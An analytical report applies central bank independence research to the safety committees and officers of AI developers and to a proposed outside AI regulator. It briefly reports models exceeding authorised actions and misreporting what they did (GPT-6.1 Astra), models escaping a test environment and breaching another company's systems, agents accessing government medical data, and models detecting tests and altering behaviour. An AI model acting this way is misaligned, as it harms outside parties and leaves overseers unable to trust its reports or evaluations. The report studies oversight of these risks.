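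In rich countries, the limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole result. The rules on appointments, policymaking and objectives added nothing significant. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* criticizes researchers for tending to neglect such findings. The findings don't prove that job protection is useless, since the features often occur together and are hard to separate statistically. But a governor who can't be dismissed may achieve little if the government can still borrow from the central bank. An inference by analogy is that protecting the members of an AI safety committee may matter less than making sure the company can't launch a model without the committee's approval.

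The evidence also fits poorly with the theory behind independence. If independence makes a promise of low inflation believable, wage-setters should respond quickly, and reducing inflation should cause less unemployment. *Declarations Are Not Enough* (Posen 1995) cites three studies, including one by Debelle and Fischer, in which reducing inflation appeared to cause more unemployment where central banks were more independent. Independent central banks may therefore lower inflation because they are willing to cause more unemployment, rather than because people believe them sooner. An AI safety authority could similarly prevent harm by blocking dangerous launches that everyone had expected it to allow, but the developer would not gain the trust that made delegation attractive in the earlier launch example.

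### Does independence deserve the credit?

Countries that dislike inflation may both keep it low and make their central banks independent. If so, independence and low inflation would be correlated even if independence had no effect on inflation.

In *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997), Campillo and Miron tested central bank independence against other explanations for inflation in 62 countries from 1973 to 1994. In the 18 rich countries, a rise in the legal independence score from 0 to 1 was associated with inflation 7.37 percentage points lower. After they controlled for past inflation, political instability, imports, public debt and several other factors, the difference fell to 3.45 points and was no longer statistically significant. Among the developing countries, more legal independence was associated with higher inflation.

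This weakens the case for independence, but it isn't strong evidence that independence has no effect. Campillo and Miron used nine explanatory factors for only 18 rich countries, so their estimate is imprecise, and the original 7.37 is well within its margin of error. Controlling for inflation between 1948 and 1972 could also hide a real effect. West Germany's central bank was already independent for much of that period, so independence may have partly caused the country's low inflation then.

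Posen argues more specifically that banks and other financial firms usually dislike inflation and lobby against it. Where they are united and politicians are open to their lobbying, they secure an independent central bank and defend it when high interest rates become unpopular. Without such defenders, a government under pressure can ignore the law or change it.

To test this, Posen built an index of how effectively the financial sector could oppose inflation. A country gets a point if its banks may combine different kinds of financial business, since this gives the sector a common interest. It gets another if someone other than the central bank supervises banks, so that they don't spend their influence fighting their regulator. A federal system earns a third point because, he argues, it favours nationally organised lobbies. He then subtracts a measure of how divided the legislature is between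 parties, since a lobby can more easily influence a few strong party leaders.

In 17 rich countries between 1950 and 1989, a high score on this index predicted both an independent central bank and low inflation. Once Posen included the index, legal independence no longer helped to predict inflation. The same was true in a group of 32 countries that included developing ones with low or moderate inflation. In the 1980s, for example, Belgium's central bank had one of the lowest scores for legal independence of any rich country. But its financial sector had the highest score on Posen's index, and inflation was only 5%.

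The index is rather indirect, however. It doesn't measure lobbying, and federalism could affect inflation in other ways. Campillo and Miron used Posen's data and found that financial opposition explained little of the difference in inflation between countries. Posen's broader claim, that an independent central bank needs defenders, doesn't depend on those defenders being banks.

Comparing the same country before and after a reform avoids some of these problems. Parkin's *The Effects of Central Bank Independence and Inflation Targeting On Macroeconomic Performance* (2014) did this for 26 advanced economies between 1980 and 2011. When a central bank became more independent, inflation fell and became steadier, with no effect on output or unemployment. Adopting an inflation target worked even better. But Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025) quotes a study of 37 advanced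 economies that found no significant effect of independence or inflation targets, and found that the general quality of a country's institutions mattered instead. The results may differ because most advanced economies have had independent central banks since the 1990s, which leaves few others to compare them with.

### Reform under weak and strong governments

Acemoglu and colleagues asked where central bank reform lowers inflation. They followed 52 countries from 1972 to 2005 and compared inflation before and after each major reform of a country's central bank law, controlling for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year. They also sorted the countries by how tightly their political systems constrained the head of government.

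They expected reform to have the largest effect in the middle group, because a tightly constrained government is unlikely to cause very high inflation anyway, and an unconstrained one can ignore the new law. In Zimbabwe, for example, inflation later soared although the country had given its central bank more independence in 1995, after pressure from the International Monetary Fund.

The results mostly support this. Among countries that reformed, inflation in the middle group fell by about 24 percentage points, calculated at the sample's average inflation rate of 58%. A few cases of extreme inflation pulled that average far above the median of 8%. Reform made no measurable difference in the most constrained countries and usually made none in the least constrained, though in some tests the least constrained countries were not distinguishable from the middle group.

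Acemoglu and colleagues don't claim that the reforms caused the whole decline. Inflation often began falling a few years earlier, and governments tended to reform the central bank as part of a larger package. Argentina, for instance, had already tied its currency to the dollar. They also doubt that time inconsistency explains very high inflation in poorer countries, where governments usually print money because they can't raise enough through taxes and borrowing. A reform that stopped this would be a success for independence, but little evidence for or against Kydland and Prescott's theory.

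Even successful reform can shift the problem elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the seesaw effect. In the 1970s, President Misael Pastrana of Colombia won broader support by having the central bank give easy credit to favoured firms and sectors. In the 1990s, President Ernesto Samper needed support just as badly after it emerged that he had received money from a drug cartel. The central bank was independent by then, so he raised public sector wages and military spending instead. Government spending also tended to rise after reform in the other countries of the middle group, though this result is less robust than the one for inflation. A safety authority that controlled only public releases might similarly lead an AI developer to use risky models more widely inside the company.

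### What presidential pressure does

Changes in the law can't explain why the Federal Reserve behaved so differently under different presidents. In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) used presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 to identify more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6. The interactions lasted 53 minutes on average, and 92% were with the chair.

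A president may also call the Fed for advice in a recession, so the number of contacts alone doesn't measure pressure. Drechsel therefore relies on the historical record of late 1971, when Nixon pressed Fed chairman Arthur Burns, a friend, to cut interest rates before the 1972 election. Drechsel uses a statistical model to look for unexpected changes in which contacts rise, interest rates fall and prices go up, and assumes that such pressure was the main reason for the surge in contacts in late 1971.

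Drechsel estimates that half as much pressure on the Fed as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7% over the following decade. He finds little evidence that it increases output, and it leaves unemployment unchanged. The model assumes that prices rise at first, so the findings are how much they rise, how long the increase lasts, and the lack of a boom. The United States also cut the dollar's link to gold in 1971, which could have distorted the results, but he found similar effects when he added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s.

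An ordinary interest rate cut does raise output in his model. He thinks political pressure is different because people can see it and therefore expect more inflation, which is close to Barro and Gordon's account. Expectations rise only after a long delay, which may be one reason the Bundesbank study of President Trump's pressure on the Fed found no such rise.

Nixon never dismissed Burns, so a count of governors would have missed all this.

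### Turkey and Jerome Powell

Counting governors would have revealed the problem in Turkey. President Erdogan dismissed three between 2019 and 2021, or one a year, which is four times the upper end of Cukierman and colleagues' threshold. The decree that first let him choose the governor himself would barely affect a legal index, because moving the appointment from the whole cabinet to one person lowers a country's score on the 1992 index by 0.0125. If the law also let the government dismiss the governor at will, after previously barring dismissal over policy, the score would fall by about another 0.04. A country could make both changes and still score well if it kept strict limits on lending to the government.

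In the United States, political pressure on the Federal Reserve grew without a comparable change in the law. Good Authority's *Can central banks and sound money survive a collapse in the rule of law?* (2025), by the political scientists Cristina Bodea and Raymond Hicks, describes Trump's repeated attacks on Jerome Powell, the Fed chair he appointed in his first term. Bodea and Hicks consider the Fed only moderately independent in law. Its governors have 14-year terms and can be removed only for cause, but the chair's term is four years, and the law doesn't explicitly protect the chair's position. Since the 1980s, they write, markets and the public have seen the Fed as more independent in practice than it is in law.

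By May 2026, the threats had reached a level not seen since 1951, according to Kohn (2026), a former vice chairman of the Fed. He thinks Trump is in effect challenging the norm that no one should be dismissed over a policy disagreement. Powell ignored the attacks for as long as he could and spoke out when they became legal. Congress did little. Members of both parties generally support the principle of independence, but many Republicans seemed reluctant to challenge the president.

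It's hard to say how much independence the Fed lost, if any. Powell resisted, Kohn thinks broad support for independence has largely held, and in June the Supreme Court exempted the Fed from its ruling on other agencies. Counting contacts, as Drechsel does, wouldn't settle the question, because social media posts and legal threats don't appear in a president's schedule of meetings.

Independence can also weaken without any attack. Schnabel (2026), a member of the ECB's Executive Board, names two causes in the lecture *The quiet erosion of central bank independence*. When public debt is very high, the bank may hesitate to raise interest rates because doing so makes it harder for the government to pay its debts. When deregulation has left the financial system fragile, the bank may hesitate for fear of causing a crisis. In both cases the bank keeps its legal powers but finds them harder to use.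 An AI safety authority could end up in the same position if a developer had so much debt that a long delay would bankrupt the company.

### Should economists stop measuring independence?

Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* argues that legal scores predict little about price stability, and that attempts to correct them often add features of practice, which makes it unclear what the index measures. Its main example is Japan, where a central bank with very little legal independence kept prices stable for years. It also argues that the Fed's high legal score overstates its independence in practice, which is the opposite of Bodea and Hicks's view. The Mercatus Center would focus on transparency and accountability instead.

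The criticism of legal scores is largely right, but it doesn't justify giving up measurement. Turnover and records of contact show things that the law doesn't, and they don't depend on anyone's impression of a bank's independence. Japan is also less of a puzzle than it looks. Cukierman and colleagues note that its Ministry of Finance, which had strong influence over the central bank, was itself unusually opposed to inflation. Because the ministry wasn't tempted to inflate, it had less need to delegate monetary policy to an independent bank.

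### Where the law helps

Bodea and Hicks report that legal independence lowers inflation most clearly in countries with a strong rule of law. In those countries, changing the central bank's charter takes time, and opponents can challenge the change in the press or in court. Acemoglu and colleagues found that reform had no effect in countries with strong constraints. The two findings seem to conflict but may be compatible, because a country can respect its laws well and have had little inflation left to remove.

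The evidence suggests that a law making the central bank independent can help keep inflation low if courts enforce it and influential people object when a government ignores it, but it doesn't show that a well-written charter is enough.

An AI safety authority would also need defenders. The closest counterparts to the banks in Posen's account may be businesses that lose money when AI models cause harm, such as insurers and companies exposed to cyberattacks. But they would be less reliable defenders than the banks, because an insurer may not learn that a developer has loosened its safeguards until claims arrive.

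## How independent the safety bodies inside AI developers are

Four bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic have a formal role in deciding whether a model is safe to launch. Cukierman and colleagues' index of central bank independence can be adapted to score how independent these bodies are.

- OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal group of company leaders that recommends safeguards.
- OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.
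- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of the company's safety policy.
- Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outside trustees who elect a majority of the company's board.

The scale below is this reference's own. It has eight questions, which count equally.

| Question | Scores 1 | Scores ½ | Scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | People with no role in launches | A board that largely overlaps with the company's | Management |
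| How long do they serve? | A fixed term of four years or more | A fixed term of more than one year | One year or less, or no published term |
| Who can remove them or take away their powers? | Nobody, except on listed grounds | A board or the shareholders | Management |
| Can they block a launch? | Yes | Only in some cases, or only as one of several approvers | No, they advise |
| Who can override them? | Only a court or legislature | A board | Management |
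| Do they have their own staff and budget? | Yes | No, but they can call on company resources or outside experts | No |
| What information do they get? | Test results as a matter of course | Briefings or board papers | Whatever management chooses to share |
| Do they gain from a launch? | They can't hold company shares | Rules limit financial motives, but members may have business ties | They hold shares or are paid in them |

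The four bodies score as follows:

| Question | OpenAI's advisory group | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's officer | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Term | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removal | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Power to block | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Override | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Staff and budget | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Information | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Financial stake | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
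| Total out of 8 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4½ |

The ECB would get full marks for terms, removal, overrides and budget, while none of the four bodies scores more than ½ on any of these. The half-point gap between OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's Trust means little, because both would have 5 points out of 9 if the power to block a launch counted double. That weighting may be fairer, because limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole link between central bank laws and inflation in rich countries, and job protection added nothing significant.

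These scores measure how independent a body is under the rules. Signs of how independent it is in practice include whether it has delayed launches, whether management has overridden its decisions, whether safety staff have left, and whether reviews finish before the launch date is set.

### An advisory group that management can overrule

In the latest version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations". The group itself approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. But it can't hold a model back if the leadership disagrees.

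The group scores well only on information, because its members are leaders from across the company and don't have to ask outsiders for test results. Their position also lowers the group's other scores, since they depend on the company for their jobs and, like most senior staff at AI companies, probably hold shares in it. The group's advice can still influence decisions, because a chief executive who rejects a written warning takes a personal risk if the model later causes harm, but only if the warning becomes known.

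The group's role has grown a little since then. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from 18 November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, use inside the company and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the advisory group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. The word "may" leaves it unclear who decides when the group gets involved. The group also settles disagreements about whether to disclose a safety incident, which gives it real power over publicity but not over launches. Any employee can propose a disclosure.

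The group's role in assessing risk may also have weak legal backing. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires. However, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that monitor OpenAI's restructuring, points out that California can penalise the company for breaching the newer document, which leaves out several of the older commitments, including the advisory group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards.

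An advisory group also depends on the staff who do the testing. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's reply that it had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The newspaper and the company agree that senior staff in different teams now hold these responsibilities. This arrangement makes Jain more important, because she sees all the results together, but the chief executive can presumably replace her.

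### A committee with a contractual veto

The Safety and Security Committee has much stronger powers, partly because of commitments OpenAI made to two state governments. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed this, but they agreed not to object in return for the commitments.

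In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the committee would belong to the nonprofit and have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. If the committee could act only when a model crossed those thresholds, its power would depend on how the company worded them. When making safety decisions, the committee and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits.

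The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings. He receives everything the board regularly receives, and any other information it is given about safety. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same powers and calls the committee a "critical decision maker". Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

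The memorandum gives the committee legal backing that an ordinary board committee lacks. A court in San Francisco can settle disputes over the memorandum, and OpenAI can't end it without California's written consent. Earlier sections suggested giving an outside party the right to sue if a company launches without its committee's approval. California has something close to that right, although it would first have to find out that OpenAI had ignored the committee.

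OpenAI must also notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority, but it doesn't need permission. The memorandum requires at least 21 days' notice for some other changes, such as a new owner or a new mission, but sets no minimum for this one. It also doesn't protect individual members of the committee. The nonprofit's board could replace a stubborn member without changing the committee's authority, so a company that wanted more compliant members would have little reason to change the committee's powers.

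Not For Private Gain reported in early September 2026 that every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the company. Since the committee consists of the nonprofit's directors, all its members but one helped to run the company whose models they could block. They have a different legal duty in each role, but the same colleagues, reputations and sources of information. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website.

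The memorandum gave OpenAI until late October, a year after the restructuring, to appoint a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had not named one by early September. The appointment would not necessarily change the committee, because the memorandum doesn't require the new director to join it.

The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee also has part-time members, but hundreds of economists prepare its forecasts. The nonprofit could get staff for the committee, because the memorandum requires the company to provide the resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what those are, the nonprofit's board has the final word. But most of the nonprofit's directors are also on the company's board, which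 would receive the demand.

It's also unclear how far the veto extends. OpenAI has not published the contract that creates it or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". The veto surely covers a model's public release, but it is less obvious whether the committee must approve a training run, a test with weak monitoring, or a new version of a model already on sale.

### Two delays and no pushback

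The best evidence of how the committee works in practice is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up a launch on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back.

Most safety bodies cannot point to delays they have requested, and these requests show that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But the lack of resistance has at least two explanations. Management may respect the committee's authority, or the committee may ask only for delays that management can easily accept. The length and cost of the delays would help show which is right, but they are not public. A week's wait for missing test results is a normal part of a launch, while a three-month delay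 as a rival released a similar model would be strong evidence of independence.

OpenAI's earlier record suggests that the timing of reviews matters as much as the power to stop a launch. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had limited safety tests for its GPT-4o model to a single week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Reviewers working under such a schedule have to justify disrupting a plan that everyone else has already accepted. OpenAI created its safety committee in late May 2024, after that launch, with Altman as a member. He left in September, when Kolter became chair and the committee no longer included executives.

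A committee that reviews launches can also miss dangers that arise before a launch. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. They made repairs after a server failure on 4 July and resumed cybersecurity tests three days later. Not For Private Gain says it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems. OpenAI's head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the breach.

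The committee's mandate covers the development of models as well as their release, so it included overseeing these tests. But part-time directors can't supervise engineers' daily decisions, and a right to see board papers doesn't help if the board hasn't heard of the problem either. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation, which is useful but different from preventing the incident.

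OpenAI's changes afterwards gave more power to people who can act quickly. In June, staff had let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. In August, OpenAI wrote that if its monitoring finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, safety, security and research staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The new procedure lets staff act without first persuading an executive and makes stopping the default when the evidence is unclear, though it doesn't make anyone more independent.

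OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify this. The value of such documents will depend on who can reject them. If the team that wants the training run also approves its safety case, even thorough documents may not make the decision more independent.

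### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within what users had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

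Scrapping Astra 6.1 was expensive for OpenAI. The decision came a day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks a private company shouldn't be making such decisions alone.

These accounts don't identify who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, and Jackson describes it as "seemingly unilateral" on OpenAI's part. If the committee ordered the company to shelve the model against Altman's wishes, this would be the clearest known example of an independent safety body using its authority. If the advisory group recommended it and Altman agreed, the internal process worked but depended on his consent. If Altman and Jain decided by themselves, the episode is evidence of their judgement in September 2026, but it is little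 guide to what would happen under different executives or stronger competition.

Management had its own reasons to be careful. The July breach had drawn a lot of unwelcome attention to OpenAI, and Jackson saw signs that investors were reacting badly to news about unsafe models. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions would also annoy paying customers. The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model that was dangerous to outsiders but pleasant to use.

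OpenAI's decision to slow training in August raises the same problem. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Its announcement explains these steps in detail but attributes them only to "we", so outsiders can't tell whether a safety body insisted on the pause or learned about it afterwards.

### Anthropic's officer and its Trust

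Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer normally has to approve the company's risk reports together with the chief executive. This gives the officer more power than OpenAI's advisory group, because the chief executive can't note the officer's objection and sign alone. But the officer is also a senior manager. In October 2024 the job went to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and co-founder, who owns a large stake in the company.

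A founder has standing inside the company and doesn't need the salary, so he may find it easier than an ordinary employee to disagree with the chief executive. But he gains more from a successful launch than almost anyone else, and he shares responsibility for the company's strategy. Putting him in charge of a safety body is like asking the finance minister's closest colleague to set interest rates. The arrangement relies on choosing a cautious person and provides few protections if the choice turns out badly.

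The officer also needs to hear about problems. In March 2026, Anthropic posted an updated policy on reporting breaches of its safety rules and protecting those who report them. The update added reporting channels and allowed staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The change is modest, but it matters because junior staff are often the first to notice that a test was rushed or skipped.

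The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent of management. When Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees served one-year terms and chose their own successors. A one-year term scores zero on the scale, but it is less of a weakness when fellow trustees, rather than the company, decide on renewal. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows that trustees may not hold company stock directly. Of the four bodies, the Trust is the best protected from the financial temptation to launch.

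In April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's safety policy gave the trustees three new powers. They can ask for an outside review of a risk report, the company needs their approval for its choice of outside reviewers, and it must brief them regularly. The approval power addresses the weakness of letting a company choose its own auditors. The briefings help too, though management still prepares them.

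The Trust has little direct control over a launch, since only risk reports that rely heavily on rivals' behaviour need its approval. A review that the trustees request may also finish after the model is in use, because a company that releases new models every few months can easily move faster than an outside reviewer.

The Trust's main power is to elect most of the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. This resembles a government's power to appoint a central bank's governor more than the governor's power to set interest rates. The trustees could choose cautious directors and replace reckless ones, but these are slow and drastic ways to stop a single launch. A chief executive who did not expect to be dismissed might reasonably ignore the trustees' doubts about a model.

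The Trust's own powers are also not fully secure. According to the October filing, they have no end date but can be amended. In 2023 Anthropic explained that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, which it called a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. The filing also shows that a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on almost everything except the election of the directors the Trust chooses.

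The founders' vote could protect the Trust or weaken it. New shareholders who wanted faster launches might struggle to change the Trust without the founders' support. But the founders include the chief executive and the company's most senior scientist, who are among the people the Trust is meant to check. If the founders and trustees disagreed about a launch, the founders could not reach a supermajority alone, but they would already hold more than half the votes they needed. Requiring several parties to agree gives the most protection when those parties want different things, and Anthropic's founders and trustees have so far had no known public conflict.

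### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities go to internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council for approval. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company and its chief AGI scientist, leads this council. The power to approve plans is stronger than an advisory role, but the framework doesn't give the members fixed terms or protect them from dismissal, and Google owns the whole company. On the scale above, the council would probably score about the same as Anthropic's officer.

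In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure that would make the lab much more independent, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks without agreeing to one, an example of a principal refusing to bind itself. The founders had the most influence over the terms before they sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, when they could still have chosen another buyer or decided not to sell.

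Meta's and xAI's 2025 frameworks provided even less independence. Meta left model approval to a leadership team, and xAI planned to make individual employees responsible for particular risks. Neither framework created a body outside management with the power to stop a launch, so both would score zero on most of the eight questions.

### Has anyone blocked a launch that management wanted?

None of these bodies is known to have blocked a launch over management's open objection. Kolter's two formal requests for a delay come closest, since the company presumably wanted to launch on the original date. But the company did not resist the requests, so they do not show that his committee could prevail if management objected.

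The lack of open conflict doesn't show whether the committees are strong or weak. If executives expect a refusal, they may improve a model before submitting it, so the committee never needs to use its veto. But there is also no open conflict when a committee, like Lohmann's central banker, anticipates management's wishes.

OpenAI has had one open conflict between directors and management, though it wasn't about a launch. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had full legal power to do this, but nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

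On this report's scale, that board would have scored well for its power to act and its lack of a financial stake. It lost because employees, investors and customers could all punish it at the same time, and nobody with comparable influence defended it. Many employees also expected to sell shares at a high price within weeks, so they had a reason to want the crisis over. A committee that stopped a valuable launch today would face pressure from many of the same people.

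The committee would also have some protection that the 2023 board lacked. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated its powers and could defend them in public or in court. In Posen's account, financial firms defend a central bank when its decisions become unpopular, and the attorneys general are the closest equivalent for the committee. But they would have to act within the few weeks before a launch, on a technical question, and probably with less information than the company.

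## A safety authority outside the developer

Unlike the committees inside OpenAI and Anthropic, a regulator or other outside body can't be dismissed by a developer, and it can make every developer in its jurisdiction hold back at once. Even a selfish developer might want such a regulator, as a way out of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

When OpenAI scrapped Astra 6.1, Jackson pointed out that Anthropic might take advantage of the delay, and that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta had strong incentives to rush out their own models. He also noted that OpenAI had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. An outside authority would therefore need a legal right to information.

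An outside authority would also have a principal, the government, with its own temptations. A government may want the economic growth expected from a new model, or a military lead over China. It may also want to reward a friendly company or punish a critical one. An authority that ministers or presidents can overrule at will might loosen safety rules to suit them, much as an internal committee might to suit a chief executive.

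### When should a democracy delegate?

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has proposed conditions for giving power to officials whom voters can't remove. In *Unelected Power*, a lecture on his book of that name, Tucker (2018) calls an agency independent only if it controls its own policy tools, its policymakers have job security, and politicians don't approve its budget every year. By this definition, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, is not independent, because Congress sets its budget annually.

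The technical difficulty of AI might seem reason enough for an independent regulator. Tucker disagrees, because experts can publish their advice and let a politician decide. A better reason, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, is to make a commitment believable when its goal already has wide political support. But most of government has some trouble keeping promises, so Tucker adds other conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints. A legislature should delegate to an independent agency only if:

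- it can specify the goal;
- society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost;
- the government would struggle to commit to the policy credibly;
- the agency's tools are likely to work, and there are relevant experts outside it;
- the agency won't have to make big choices about distribution or values, or shift political power;
- the legislature can oversee both the agency and the policy;
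- society can give officials enough esteem to keep them loyal to the goal.

Applying these conditions to AI is an inference. It is easy to specify a goal for AI safety, but hard to check whether an authority is meeting it. For financial stability, Tucker suggests limiting how often the country should expect a crisis like that of 2008. A legislature could similarly require that the annual chance of an AI disaster killing more than 1,000 people stay below 0.1%. But as with launches, a few years without a disaster would be little evidence that the country was meeting this limit. A narrower goal is easier to monitor. The law could require that a skilled outside team fail to extract instructions for a biological weapon from a model in 200 hours. The authority could check this before each launch, but the test would cover only one danger.

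Tucker contrasts financial stability, where the public broadly agrees on what it wants, with environmental policy, where it doesn't. AI safety includes both kinds of question. Hardly anyone wants AI to help terrorists, but people disagree about how fast AI should advance. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until a new cabinet agency is in place, while President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. An independent authority can't settle a disagreement like that on the public's behalf.

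AI safety meets the commitment condition most clearly. Tucker warns that politicians may tolerate reckless financial markets because voters enjoy the boom, and they could treat an AI boom the same way. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that AI-related shares fell in July when the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a cheaper rival to the leading American models. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. Kimi K3 made delaying American launches look more damaging, though it didn't make any American model safer to launch. Because a new rival is still relevant information, the law would have to specify in advance how much weight the authority should give to foreign competition.

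The authority's tools are a bigger problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that there is no settled science of testing advanced models, and that a certificate can become outdated when a model changes. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, adds that recent models can detect tests and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve this. The people who can test these models well increasingly work for the companies that build them. And no national authority can stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights.

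An agency may merit independence even if its tools are imperfect. *Money and Banking* concedes that nobody can reliably predict the effects of many tools for preventing financial crises, but still finds the case for an independent central bank compelling in this area. A safety authority can also do some good with a test that finds only half of the dangerous models, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

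Blocking a launch has distributional effects, since it sends customers and revenue to rivals. Bank regulation has such side effects too, and Tucker's condition rules out only big distributional choices. It is harder to defend letting unelected officials decide which hospitals or foreign governments get a powerful model first, or whether the army may use one that the public can't. Leaving those decisions to elected politicians would narrow the authority's job, but the Council on Foreign Relations warns that the public would not trust a body that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Politicians would have to deal with those concerns through other laws.

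Legislative oversight would also be difficult. Tucker calls bank supervision a "trust us" regime because supervisors say they can't publish the condition of individual banks, so legislators can't judge their work until a bank fails. An AI authority would also have reason to keep its findings secret, because publishing a detailed account of how a model could help build a weapon might be dangerous.

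An authority that only had to prevent AI from causing mass deaths would come closest to meeting Tucker's conditions, provided politicians set the acceptable level of risk and tests improve. An authority that decided how fast AI should advance would fail his condition on public preferences and probably the one on distribution. Tucker considers it sensible to keep such decisions under political control.

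### What the Supreme Court left for a new agency

In the United States, Congress could not easily protect even a narrow AI authority from the president. The Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. A statute allowed the president to dismiss its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two of them because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

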